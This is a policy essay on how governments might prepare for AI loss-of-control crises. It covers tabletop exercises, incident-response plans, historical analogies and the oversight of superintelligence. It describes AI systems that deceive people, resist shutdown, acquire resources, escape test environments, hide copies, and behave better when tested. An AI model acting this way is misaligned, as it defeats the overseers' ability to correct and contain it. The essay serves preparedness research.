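The best evidence about serving officials comes from exercises for senior government policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, the UK's AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, published the results in 2026. Each exercise had 15 to 20 players, so the three together involved roughly three times as many officials as all four runs of Robot Insurgency.

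*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how the officials played cabinet members dealing with FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. The cabinet members' own government had publicly backed and funded the company that made it.

The officials got stuck early, debating whether they faced a routine security problem or a national crisis instead of responding to it. Nobody had agreed beforehand on how many attacks, or how much damage, would count as a national crisis. They also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, which made it hard to decide what to protect first.

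They also had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them, including its own risk assessment. The developer had an obvious interest in playing down the risk, and the government had an interest in believing the company, because acting against it would mean admitting that ministers had backed the wrong project. But public money gave the government some leverage. Shamir and colleagues suggest using funding and procurement to obtain more information from developers. A government would be wise to write that requirement into the contract before it needs the information.

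In the second turn, another company released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Any influence the cabinet had over FlowGPT's developer was now nearly useless, since criminals could download the rival model and run it themselves. The officials considered asking other countries for help but couldn't agree on whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries. International negotiations were also too slow to help during the crisis.

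Real criminals already mix tools this way. Curi reports that a hacker allegedly used Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers and then asked an American model, Claude, where to sell it.

Some of these failures would be much easier to fix than others. A cabinet could agree in an afternoon to treat an AI-enabled attack as a national emergency if, say, ten hospitals lose their computers for more than a day. That threshold might turn out to be wrong, but arguing about it in advance takes far less work than building a team that can evaluate a frontier model.

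### An earlier game and a day in Ottawa

Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Britain and the United States began developing in 2018, predates the RAND series. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Two teams play governments, usually the American and Chinese ones, and two play technology companies. In each turn, every team divides its research effort and takes two policy actions, and it can keep either of these secret. A facilitator decides what happens next, partly by rolling dice.

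Governments in these games were usually slow, reacting to the last generation of AI while companies built the next. Companies emphasised safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it in private. Teams constantly stole one another's models and research secrets. Agreements between countries were hard to reach and could collapse after an American election. Games that ended well nearly always involved cooperation. Pausing before AGI often prevented a catastrophe, although the facilitators thought a pause was perhaps less realistic.

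The designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median forecasts to unsettle the players. To their dismay, the fast version proved surprisingly accurate. A game can evidently prepare people for events its designers consider unlikely.

It is weaker evidence about how governments behave. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Universities, think tanks, AI companies, insurers and training courses hosted most of the rest, and the listed types of host don't include government departments. Players who already thought governments were slow may have played them that way. The rules might have contributed too, since a team with only two policy actions per turn can't respond to everything. The players were mostly European and American, so their portrayal of China as at least as careful about safety as the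 United States is little evidence of whether it is.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. The three facilitators designed the game, recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks, and wrote up the results. They filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, so part of the analysis relies on memory.

The Canadian government's scenario day on 26 March 2025 involved more officials but put them under less pressure. About 30 people took part in Ottawa, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. They received a background paper beforehand and discussed five possible states of AI in 2030, from stalled progress to a rogue superintelligence. Their main conclusion was that governments must prepare for the full range, including superintelligence within five years.

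*AI National Security Scenarios* separates "no regrets" policies that would help in most futures, such as monitoring AI incidents, from "necessary bets" that matter mainly in one. The bets include kill switches, stockpiles and citizen defence brigades, in case a superintelligence escapes control. The report recommends starting on both kinds of policy as soon as possible, because some bets would take too long to prepare once they became necessary.

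It did not limit these proposals to what is politically feasible now, because it assumed that a shock could suddenly make drastic measures acceptable. The 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic both did this. But training a defence brigade takes longer than the few days in which a shock can change what voters and politicians will accept. The Canadian approach is good for finding measures that governments have neglected. It reveals less about where a real cabinet would get stuck, because nobody in Ottawa had to choose between the measures under time pressure.

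### Who has a plan?

At a Washington symposium in April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology had participants play the CIA, the State Department, China and others, working from ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant, Peter Huang, as saying afterwards that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such a crisis. He also doubted that anyone could write a plan that covered every possibility.

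Several researchers have since tried to write parts of one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reports that governments and companies had no shared way to analyse loss of control, no agreement on the best warning signs, and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Ordinary cybersecurity tools might not be enough to contain an AI system, and containment could fail altogether if the system had gained control of a lot of resources before anyone noticed. The paper recommends tracking compute, making companies report incidents, protecting whistleblowers and practising how to escalate a warning.

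*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies to AI a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven warning signs, including deceiving people, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission, and sets out a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, researchers have seen the behaviour only in controlled tests. Level 4 applies when incidents are widespread in real use, when three or more of the signs appear in a single case, or when an AI has hidden its strategy or caused measurable harm. At level 5, people's controls on the AI have failed.

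A scale like this could have spared the European officials some of their debate. But all seven indicators had already appeared in some form by February 2026, so their presence alone can't signal an emergency. Officials would have to judge how widespread and serious the indicators were. They would also need to know what to do at each level, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave to later publications.

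*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) set out a response plan that Gruetzemacher (2026) considers the most specific up to that point. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* divides the response into containing the system, neutralising it and recovering from the damage. The order matters because the AI can start again if officials reconnect the networks before they have dealt with every hidden copy.

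Gruetzemacher proposes different responses to accidents and hostile AI systems. An accident might involve thousands of AI agents interacting too fast for people to intervene, much as trading programs can cause a market crash. For these, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. A hostile AI would adapt to whatever people did, so he proposes measures that escalate with the severity of the incident. The mildest include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next level includes shutting down networks and denying the AI compute. The most extreme is cutting off power and industrial production, and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

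The framework leaves out detection, verification and relations between countries. Gruetzemacher argues that the response should work even if detection works badly. That is plausible for circuit breakers, which can trip without anyone knowing the cause, but much less plausible for extreme measures against a hostile AI. The players in Robot Insurgency couldn't choose a response until they knew who was attacking, and a president is unlikely to black out the country without good evidence of who is responsible.

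His advice about resilience is more convincing. Leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know that people will still have food, medicine and some electricity afterwards. The Robot Insurgency players similarly asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care. Governments can start building these backups without deciding whether a rogue AI is likely, because the backups would also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack.

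*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) estimates how much a government would need to have ready. It lists 65 capabilities and rates 13 of them against a range of scenarios. Some loss-of-control scenarios require 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitutes, so the whole response could fail if one were missing. If each of the 12 had a 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only about 28 percent, by the same arithmetic as for the seven functions. Existing institutions could partly handle biological and cyber crises, but governments could improvise much less of the response to a loss of control.

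Nine of the 13 capabilities would also be useful in catastrophes that don't threaten humanity's survival, so a government could justify them without taking a view on superintelligence. The other four are for containing compute, models, their deployment and infrastructure, and are needed only in the existential scenarios. But these four are close to what the Robot Insurgency players most wanted when they tried to work out what they could switch off.

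These are all researchers' proposals. California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report AI incidents. But The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI emergencies, points out that the United States has no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

AI companies have been rehearsing for a crisis too. Curi reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have privately worked through how the public and politicians might turn on them after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. OpenAI says it doesn't treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. The companies expect no regulation to pass for now but want to influence the laws that leaders will turn to after a catastrophe. If a crisis comes soon, the companies Congress wants to regulate may have the most detailed proposals ready.

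### How much can a game prove?

Exercises are good at revealing gaps in preparation. If experienced officials ask who could shut down a city's delivery robots and nobody in the room knows, that is useful evidence of a gap, even if the scenario is far-fetched. It isn't conclusive, because some agency may already have a plan that the players, who had no time to prepare, didn't know about. But a plan that senior officials have never heard of would be of limited use in the first hours of a crisis.

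An exercise can't show how likely a crisis is, because its designers have decided that it will happen. RAND chose to focus on loss of control because the potential harm was very large, while acknowledging that it was unclear how the danger might arise. The designers also decided how far the agents had spread by the second turn, which is why many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. If the agents had reached only three data centres, the same players might have been fairly confident. Because players learned from the second briefing that an AI was responsible, the exercise couldn't test whether real agencies would work that out within a week.

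The choice of players also matters. RAND mostly invited officials whose offices dealt with AI, who had shown an interest in it, or whom its own experts recommended. A real crisis would involve whoever held office at the time, including people who had never thought about AI. But they would have lawyers, classified intelligence, large staffs and more than two hours. So the exercises could make governments look better or worse than they are, and there is no good way to tell which from the results.

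Robot Insurgency also ends when the players make their recommendation. Nobody plays a company that refuses to cooperate, a judge who blocks an order or a Chinese official who doesn't answer the phone. The exercise can therefore test how well people understand a crisis and decide what to do, but it hardly tests whether a government can compel, verify or respond. It can't test whether a government can sustain an effort, because the imaginary crisis lasts a week.

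Some newer exercises have active opponents or involve the companies directly. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran one for members of two House committees. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the lawmakers played the United States, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China. Such an agent can exploit a bad decision, but its training on past operations may not prepare it for new tactics. The US Army has held an exercise with Cyber Command and executives from 14 technology companies, in which an enemy's AI kept adapting its attacks to the Army's defences. Breaking Defense reports that the exercise led officials to ask whether people should be less involved in decisions during a war than in peacetime.

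Outsiders often can't check what happened in such games. At a lawmakers' war game in July, the organisers asked reporters to leave so that the players could speak candidly, according to Defense One (2026). That probably made the discussion more honest, but the public has to rely on the organisers' account.

The American and European exercises reached many of the same conclusions, especially that governments lack plans and need independent technical expertise. RAND helped design most of the exercises and used the same two-turn method, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. But a real event also supports these conclusions. When OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, the EU's AI Office learned about it from OpenAI, just as the imaginary European cabinets had to rely on FlowGPT's developer.

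RAND plans to run Robot Insurgency again with some changes, perhaps letting players identify the attacker quickly or giving them better-protected infrastructure. This would be more informative than repeating the same exercise, provided that the groups were similar and the rest of the scenario stayed the same. If players knew from the start that an AI was responsible and still couldn't work out what to switch off, better attribution alone would not have been enough.

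## How well have past plans judged what governments could do?

Real emergencies and treaties test governments more severely than exercises do, because nobody adjusts the difficulty or plays the part of the opponent. In a few cases, people also wrote down beforehand what they expected of governments. A handful of famous cases can show which jobs people misjudged, but not how often governments fail.

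### The best-prepared country in the world

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by how well prepared they were for an outbreak. It covered prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms and overall vulnerability to biological threats. The United States came first, Britain second and New Zealand 35th. Covid-19 appeared within months, and in the first year the United States and Britain had some of the highest death rates among rich countries, while New Zealand had one of the lowest.

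Researchers soon checked whether this was true of countries in general. If the index worked, countries with higher scores should have had fewer deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the scores with deaths per million up to July 2020 and found a correlation of 0.31. The correlation for the Joint External Evaluation, another well-known measure of preparedness, was 0.37. Both correlations were weak, and both were positive, meaning that higher scores went with more deaths. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published attempts to test the index against the pandemic found that it failed.

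Those results depend on when researchers stopped counting deaths. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that among the major EU countries and Britain, those rated better prepared had more deaths per head early in the pandemic, with a correlation of 0.52. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that the countries rated better prepared had fewer deaths, as expected. One plausible explanation is that the first wave hit well-connected countries hardest, while capacity mattered more once there were vaccines to distribute.

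The data are also in dispute. A country that tests few people reports few Covid deaths, which makes poorly prepared countries look good. Excess mortality avoids this problem by comparing deaths from all causes with the number in a normal period, but researchers have to estimate it for many poor countries because they don't register every death. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weak from 2022 to 2024. In most years, the link was not statistically significant among advanced economies alone or emerging ones alone, so the index may partly have been measuring wealth.

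The index was probably much better than its early critics thought, but still not very good. Even with Goldschmidt's correlation of −0.55, it accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation in death rates. The World Bank's general score for government effectiveness explained about as much in the Economics Observatory's comparison, though the two studies covered different countries and used different measures of death.

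The index gave countries credit for their laboratories and plans, but had no good way to predict whether leaders would use them. In February 2020, American public health laboratories waited weeks for working test kits because the first ones were faulty. A ranking of governments' readiness for AI could easily repeat the mistake by counting testing institutes and incident-reporting laws, and the mistake would be harder to correct. Epidemiologists could compare the index with deaths in dozens of countries within months. A ranking for AI may have no similar data to be checked against, and AI systems, unlike viruses, may behave differently when they are being tested.

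### Crimson Contagion

The United States, which the index ranked first, had just rehearsed for a pandemic. From January to August 2019, its health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise involving 12 states and many federal agencies. In the scenario, travellers returning from China brought a new flu virus that infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. US Covid deaths passed 586,000 in the spring of 2021.

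The department's October 2019 draft report described much of what went wrong a few months later. Federal agencies weren't sure which of them was in charge. States didn't know how to ask for equipment, and American manufacturers couldn't make enough masks and other protective gear. Officials were unsure how to use the Defense Production Act, and the government lacked a clear source of money for the response.

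The first American Covid case was confirmed in January 2020, about five months after the exercise ended. That was too little time to build mask factories, which excuses some of the failure to fix these problems. But the mask shortage was known before the exercise. The national stockpile had handed out most of its N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic, and successive governments had not replaced them. Settling which agency was in charge would also have taken little time or money.

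Crimson Contagion was a good exercise that had little effect. It helped officials notice and understand the problems, but nobody with a budget had to respond to the report. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) recommend regular AI drills and suggest that governments update their plans to fix any problems the drills reveal. That second step failed in 2019. A drill would be more useful if an official had to say publicly, by a fixed date, which of its findings the government had dealt with.

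Governments start from a worse position on AI than on flu in one respect. Crimson Contagion tested agencies that had been planning for flu for decades, and it mostly found problems with coordination and supplies. The AI exercises found that basic plans and expertise were missing, which takes longer to fix. But some of what is missing is cheap. A mask stockpile costs money every year because masks expire, while a list of which official can order which data centre to disconnect costs almost nothing to maintain.

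### A vaccine in under a year

A few months after failing to supply masks, the same government did far better with vaccines than most experts had expected. In early 2020 Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease scientist, said a vaccine would take at least a year to 18 months, and many specialists thought that was optimistic. The fastest vaccine until then, for mumps, had taken about four years.

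Operation Warp Speed, which President Trump announced in May 2020, aimed to have the first doses ready by January 2021. The government backed several vaccines that used different technologies, in case some failed. It also paid companies to start manufacturing before anyone knew whether their vaccines worked. It risked losing that money if a trial failed so that doses would be ready if the trial succeeded. The government used the Defense Production Act, which had confused officials in Crimson Contagion, to give vaccine makers priority for supplies. American regulators authorised two vaccines in December, ahead of schedule.

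It is debatable how much credit the state deserves for this. Scientists had been working on mRNA vaccines for many years, and Pfizer, whose vaccine came first, took no development money from the programme, though it had a government order worth nearly $2 billion. The vaccination campaign, which relied most on public administration, was the weakest part. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but only about three million had received a first dose by then. That problem lasted only months, however, and by the end of April 2021 about 100 million Americans were fully vaccinated.

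Operation Warp Speed paid companies to do what they already wanted to do, but faster and with less financial risk. A company forced to stop a training run, by contrast, would lose money and have good reason to sue. Warp Speed is therefore little evidence that the US government could carry out the 2029 pause in *AI 2040*.

Warp Speed is better evidence about building the equipment for such a pause. Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost far less than Warp Speed did. A government could fund several competing designs and start manufacturing them before it knew which worked best. Deciding when a device was good enough would be the difficult part. In vaccine trials, researchers compare tens of thousands of people and count who gets sick. A monitoring device has to work against engineers who will keep looking for ways around it, so a good trial result could be out of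 date a year later.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its declared nuclear material. The inspectors visited the main research centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and reported nothing seriously wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much broader powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had not visited before the war.

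The earlier inspectors had mostly done the job that governments gave them, which was to check that Iraq still had the material it had declared. They had little authority or information to look for anything else. People who took a clean report to mean that Iraq had no weapons programme were concluding more than the inspections could show. National intelligence agencies also did poorly. The American list of bombing targets at the start of the war included two nuclear sites, and UN inspectors eventually found more than 20.

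The IAEA then began using satellite images and intelligence from member states, and taking swabs that can reveal tiny traces of enriched uranium. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a country declares far more of its nuclear activity and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. More than 140 countries now have one in force. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran has twice stopped applying its own.

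Iraq also tested the reformed system. In March 2003, after about three months of renewed inspections, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The American and British governments suspected otherwise and invaded less than two weeks later, but the IAEA was right. These governments had underestimated the inspectors, whereas before 1991 people had overestimated them.

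This history supports the emphasis in *AI 2040* on searching for undeclared chips as well as checking the declared ones, but it also suggests that such a search would be difficult. Enriching uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later. Training an AI model uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but so does other work in a data centre, and afterwards the result is a file. Inspectors would therefore have to catch a secret training run while it was happening, or find the chips. However, very few factories can make the best chips, so those factories' sales records would give inspectors a better starting point than they had in Iraq.

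Private ownership would change the problem again, because a company in the United States or China might hide a project from its government, which would then unknowingly make a false declaration. In Iraq, the state was hiding its own programme.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

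The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and at about the same time began expanding its weapons programme. Much of the new work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines and vaccines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that explanation believable for years.

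Western governments suspected a violation but didn't know the size of the programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. British and American visitors to the laboratories in 1991 still met with denials and evasion. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The treaty still has no inspectorate, largely because the United States rejected a draft verification agreement in 2001.

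People who signed the treaty in good faith relied too much on a promise that nobody could check. Some had reasons to trust it. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, and many officials thought a rival would gain little by cheating because such weapons had little military use, though the Soviet leadership disagreed. An AI agreement would have less of this protection against cheating, since hardly anyone thinks superintelligence would be useless.

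The scale of the Soviet programme makes the failure more worrying. Tens of thousands of people shared the secret, yet it lasted well over a decade, and the decisive information came from one man, Pasechnik. A secret AI project might need only a few hundred researchers, with AI systems doing much of the other work, so there would be fewer potential defectors. But those researchers might be more willing to talk, because people at AI companies change jobs often, have friends at rival firms and take a much smaller risk than Pasechnik did. Wasil and colleagues propose regular interviews with company staff and a hotline answered by AI specialists, which would be inexpensive ways to encourage them to come forward. In their main scenario, worried employees at an AI company would have made good whistleblowers but didn't know whom to contact.

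### What *AI 2027* predicted about governments

AI scenarios are too recent to have a record like this, but *AI 2027* made some dated predictions that can already be checked. Lifland, one of its co-authors, said in a podcast interview (AXRP's *50*, 2026) that the writers tried to describe what they thought most likely on major questions, including how involved governments would be, but also added many specific details that they knew would probably be wrong. It is therefore fairer to judge the scenario on its general direction than on those details.

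The best-known grading of a past scenario, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), is of limited use here because the scenario's predictions for 2025 hardly mention governments. It found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule. Its most relevant finding is that the top American companies were within about two months of each other, whereas the scenario had the leader ahead by three to nine months. A government that wanted to slow development would therefore have to restrain several companies at once, because if it stopped only one, another would take the lead.

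*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), an independent tracker, rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track by April 2026. That is 51 percent of the total, but 87 percent of the 31 that had received a clear verdict. The other 22 were still emerging or couldn't yet be tested. The tracker found that capabilities were mostly behind schedule, predictions about safety, security and governance were doing better, and relations between the Pentagon and AI companies were developing ahead of schedule.

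FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) looks more closely at governments. FutureSearch supplied some of the scenario's original forecasts, so it isn't a fully independent judge, but it had been more conservative about timing than the main writers. The table combines the update's evidence with other sources. The last four rows cover events the scenario placed in 2027 or expectations its writers expressed separately.

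| Prediction | Expected | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| China begins to nationalise AI research | Mid-2026 | No public sign by April 2026 | Probably wrong or late |
| The Pentagon quietly expands its direct contracts with the leading company | Late 2026 | Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 | Right and early, but not quiet for long |
| Bureaucracy makes the Pentagon slow to adopt the company's AI | Late 2026 | A dispute over permitted uses disrupted Anthropic's work | Different obstacle |
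| The government is unlikely to intervene in a major way yet | Before AI can do a research engineer's job | The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February 2026 | Wrong, if this counts as major |
| The company sidelines staff who sympathise with AI safety | May 2027 | The government tried to exclude a whole safety-focused company | Early, in another form |
| Officials plan to use the Defense Production Act to take rivals' compute | August 2027 | The Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic remove safeguards | Early, for another purpose |
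| Courts are too slow or deferential to interfere | 2027 | A federal judge blocked the Pentagon's label within weeks | Early evidence against |

*AI 2027* predicted that China's government would set up a system for companies to share their research, then move the best researchers and over 80 percent of new AI chips to a huge site beside a nuclear power plant. Early in 2026, traders on a small play-money market, Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, gave nationalisation a 9 percent chance. FutureSearch took the lack of news as evidence that China would matter less than the scenario suggested, but allowed that outsiders might not know what was happening. Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, is a reason to give that possibility some weight, although moving most of a country's new chips to one place would be hard to hide from satellites.

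The prediction about the Pentagon did much better. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) reports that the potential value of the Defense Department's new AI contracts rose from $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion between two periods, the second ending in March 2026. The second period was about 50 percent longer, so the 21-fold increase in the total was about a 14-fold increase in the monthly rate. Potential value is the most the department might pay, and agencies across the whole federal government had actually committed $7.2 billion. Still, military interest in AI clearly grew very fast, as the scenario predicted.

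The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, did not foresee how the military would use its influence. The project's *About Us* page said that major government intervention was unlikely before anyone built an automated research engineer. But in early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to allow uses of its models that the company had ruled out, including autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon gave it a label normally meant for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. OpenAI accepted terms that Anthropic had turned down and expanded its own contract.

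A less clear case may support the same conclusion. Astral Codex Ten credits *AI 2027* with predicting "something like the fight over Fable", a model that Anthropic released in 2026. Apolo's company blog post *AI 2027 in 2026* (2026) says the US government ordered Fable taken down soon after its release, but doesn't give the grounds or the law involved. If that is accurate, the government can get a model withdrawn faster than its formal powers suggest.

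The Anthropic court case is evidence against a different assumption in Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes to the scenario, that the courts could not stop the leading company. A judge acted within weeks and called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". But she was protecting a company from the government, and stopping a company the president supported would be harder. The ruling also may not have undone the damage. In May, Denford and colleagues still wrote that the label had effectively ended Anthropic's work with the federal government.

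Lifland gives a reason why a detailed scenario would miss a dispute like this. Suppose something very strange has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely event for each month will never include a strange one, although the chance of at least one over two years is about 52 percent (1 − 0.97^24). He thinks *AI 2027* should perhaps have included more such events. This seems right for governments, because a few officials can change a policy overnight, while the growth of compute depends on thousands of decisions that mostly average out.

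The older prediction that the US government would take over AGI development has not yet been proved right or wrong. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found no formal government project by mid-2026. So far the government has bought AI and disputed the terms of those purchases, but it has not tried to run the laboratories.

### Which jobs did people misjudge?

People most often overestimated governments' ability to notice what was happening. Inspectors and intelligence agencies missed most of Iraq's programme, Western governments underestimated the Soviet one for years, and the country with the best preparedness score couldn't test for Covid in the first weeks. Iraq and the Soviet Union were hiding the evidence. AI developers can do the same, and models may behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

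People also overestimated how well governments would sustain their efforts between crises, as the empty mask stockpile shows. The main counterexample is the IAEA, which kept improving for years after Iraq, probably because it had permanent staff who worked only on safeguards and didn't want to repeat a public failure. The testing institutes in Britain and the United States could develop in the same way, but the American one has not yet kept a director for long enough.

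The government was better at compelling and responding than expected when it badly wanted a result. Operation Warp Speed, which sought a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which sought fewer restrictions on military AI in 2026, both show that the government can put enormous money and pressure behind a goal within months. A plan for superintelligence that assumes only a more forceful government could therefore end up with one that uses its force to speed up AI development.

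The analogies are weakest on speed. Six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's programme and the Additional Protocol, and 13 between the Sverdlovsk leak and Yeltsin's admission. Governments in *AI 2027* have about nine months. Of these efforts, only Warp Speed would fit in that time. It took seven months from its announcement to the first authorised vaccine, and it could move that fast because the United States already had vaccine companies, a regulator that could refuse approval, and a method of running trials that nearly everyone trusted.

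## Could institutions oversee systems more capable than their own staff?

The US Food and Drug Administration, which authorised the Covid vaccines, employs scientists who understand clinical trials about as well as the drug companies' scientists do. The agency could follow a company's reasoning, check its data and, if it wasn't satisfied, keep the vaccine off the market. Most oversight of experts works in a similar way, with an overseer who understands what the expert is doing, checks whether it worked, and can replace the expert if it didn't.

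According to the argument from capability asymmetry, a superintelligence would remove all of these abilities at once:

1. To oversee an agent, an institution must be able to understand it, check its work and replace it.
2. An institution can do these things only if its people think roughly as well as the agent does.
3. No institution's people would think nearly as well as a superintelligence.
4. So no institution could oversee a superintelligence.

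Step 3 is true almost by definition, and step 1 is hard to deny. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether overseers must think roughly as well as the agent they oversee. Rost calls this condition "cognitive comparability". Rost argues that theories of government have relied on it without stating it because everyone who has governed so far has been human.

### Six tests for a superintelligent official

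Rost examines an imaginary institution in which a superintelligent system gets one public job, such as checking whether countries are keeping to a treaty. A constitution limits the job, elected governments keep every power they haven't delegated, and people can suspend or dissolve the arrangement, which lapses unless they renew it. Rost assumes the system is at least trying to do its job.

The table gives the six dimensions on which Rost judges this institution, with an existing institution that illustrates each one.

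| Dimension | What it requires | Existing example | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legitimacy** | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | A risk-scoring tool in American courts | Fails, and needs new theory |
| **Accountability** | Overseers can see what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| **Corrigibility** | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
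| **Non-domination** | Citizens can contest and control its power | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| **Subsidiarity** | It does only what lower levels of government can't | National parliaments' check on EU laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| **Resilience** | Government can carry on if it breaks down | Financial regulation since 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

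Institutional design might repair the failures of subsidiarity and resilience. Subsidiarity fails because the system would do almost everything better than the governments below it, so they would keep giving it more to do. It might also exceed its powers in a crisis, do well, and get approval afterwards. Constitutions that are hard to amend, emergency rules agreed beforehand and an independent court for boundary disputes could slow this transfer of power. Resilience fails because the arrangement relies on a single system. A government could instead use several that check one another. These are hard problems, but constitutional lawyers have worked on similar ones for centuries.

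Legitimacy is more difficult. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. A diligent reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion because judge and reader think in the same way. To give reasons that people could follow, a superintelligence might have to leave out whatever made its decision better than a human one. Rost accepts that if its reasoning turned out to be merely hidden, the problem would become one of engineering.

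The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. The usual remedy is to reform the institution or replace its officials. When a system is more capable than its overseers, the power comes from the gap in ability, which would remain after any reform.

These two objections apply mainly to a superintelligence that has authority over citizens. Loss of control depends more on accountability and corrigibility, the two dimensions that Rost thinks technical progress might rescue. The outlook for keeping control is therefore better than four failures out of six suggests, although nobody has the necessary techniques yet. A system might accept correction because it truly valued doing so, but giving it that value is the alignment problem again. Engineers might build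 constraints that it couldn't get around, but nobody has shown how to do this for a superintelligence. Rost also leaves open that a system might choose to stay correctable because it needed people's trust.

Safeguards that normally back each other up might also fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, it still has to answer a legislature's questions, and politicians can still appoint a different governor. With a superintelligence, understanding its explanations, judging its answers and knowing when to replace it would all require the same ability to evaluate the system. A government without this ability would gain little from more hearings or annual reports.

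### When less expert bodies oversee experts

Central banks are good evidence that overseers don't need to be as expert as the people they oversee. Few legislators could build a central bank's economic model, but they can see whether inflation is near its target, and their staff economists can help them question the bank's explanations when it isn't. Legislators mostly need to understand the bank's results, not its reasoning. Patients do much the same when they choose a surgeon by her record.

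Rost considers judging by results the most promising way to justify an AI's authority, but expects it to get harder as the gap in capability widens. A superintelligence could anticipate and influence the measures people used to judge it. It might also change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. A legislature can forgive a central bank for a year of high inflation and learn from it, but safety is harder to judge by results because a system could have a perfect record until the day people lost control of it.

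COMPAS, a tool courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend, shows that oversight can fail even when a system is no more intelligent than its overseers. It is a simple statistical model, but its developer kept its workings secret. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges keep using it, as long as they were warned about its limitations and did not let it determine sentences. Rost cites later research that found COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information. The court's difficulty was the developer's secrecy, which a legislature could have ended by requiring disclosure.

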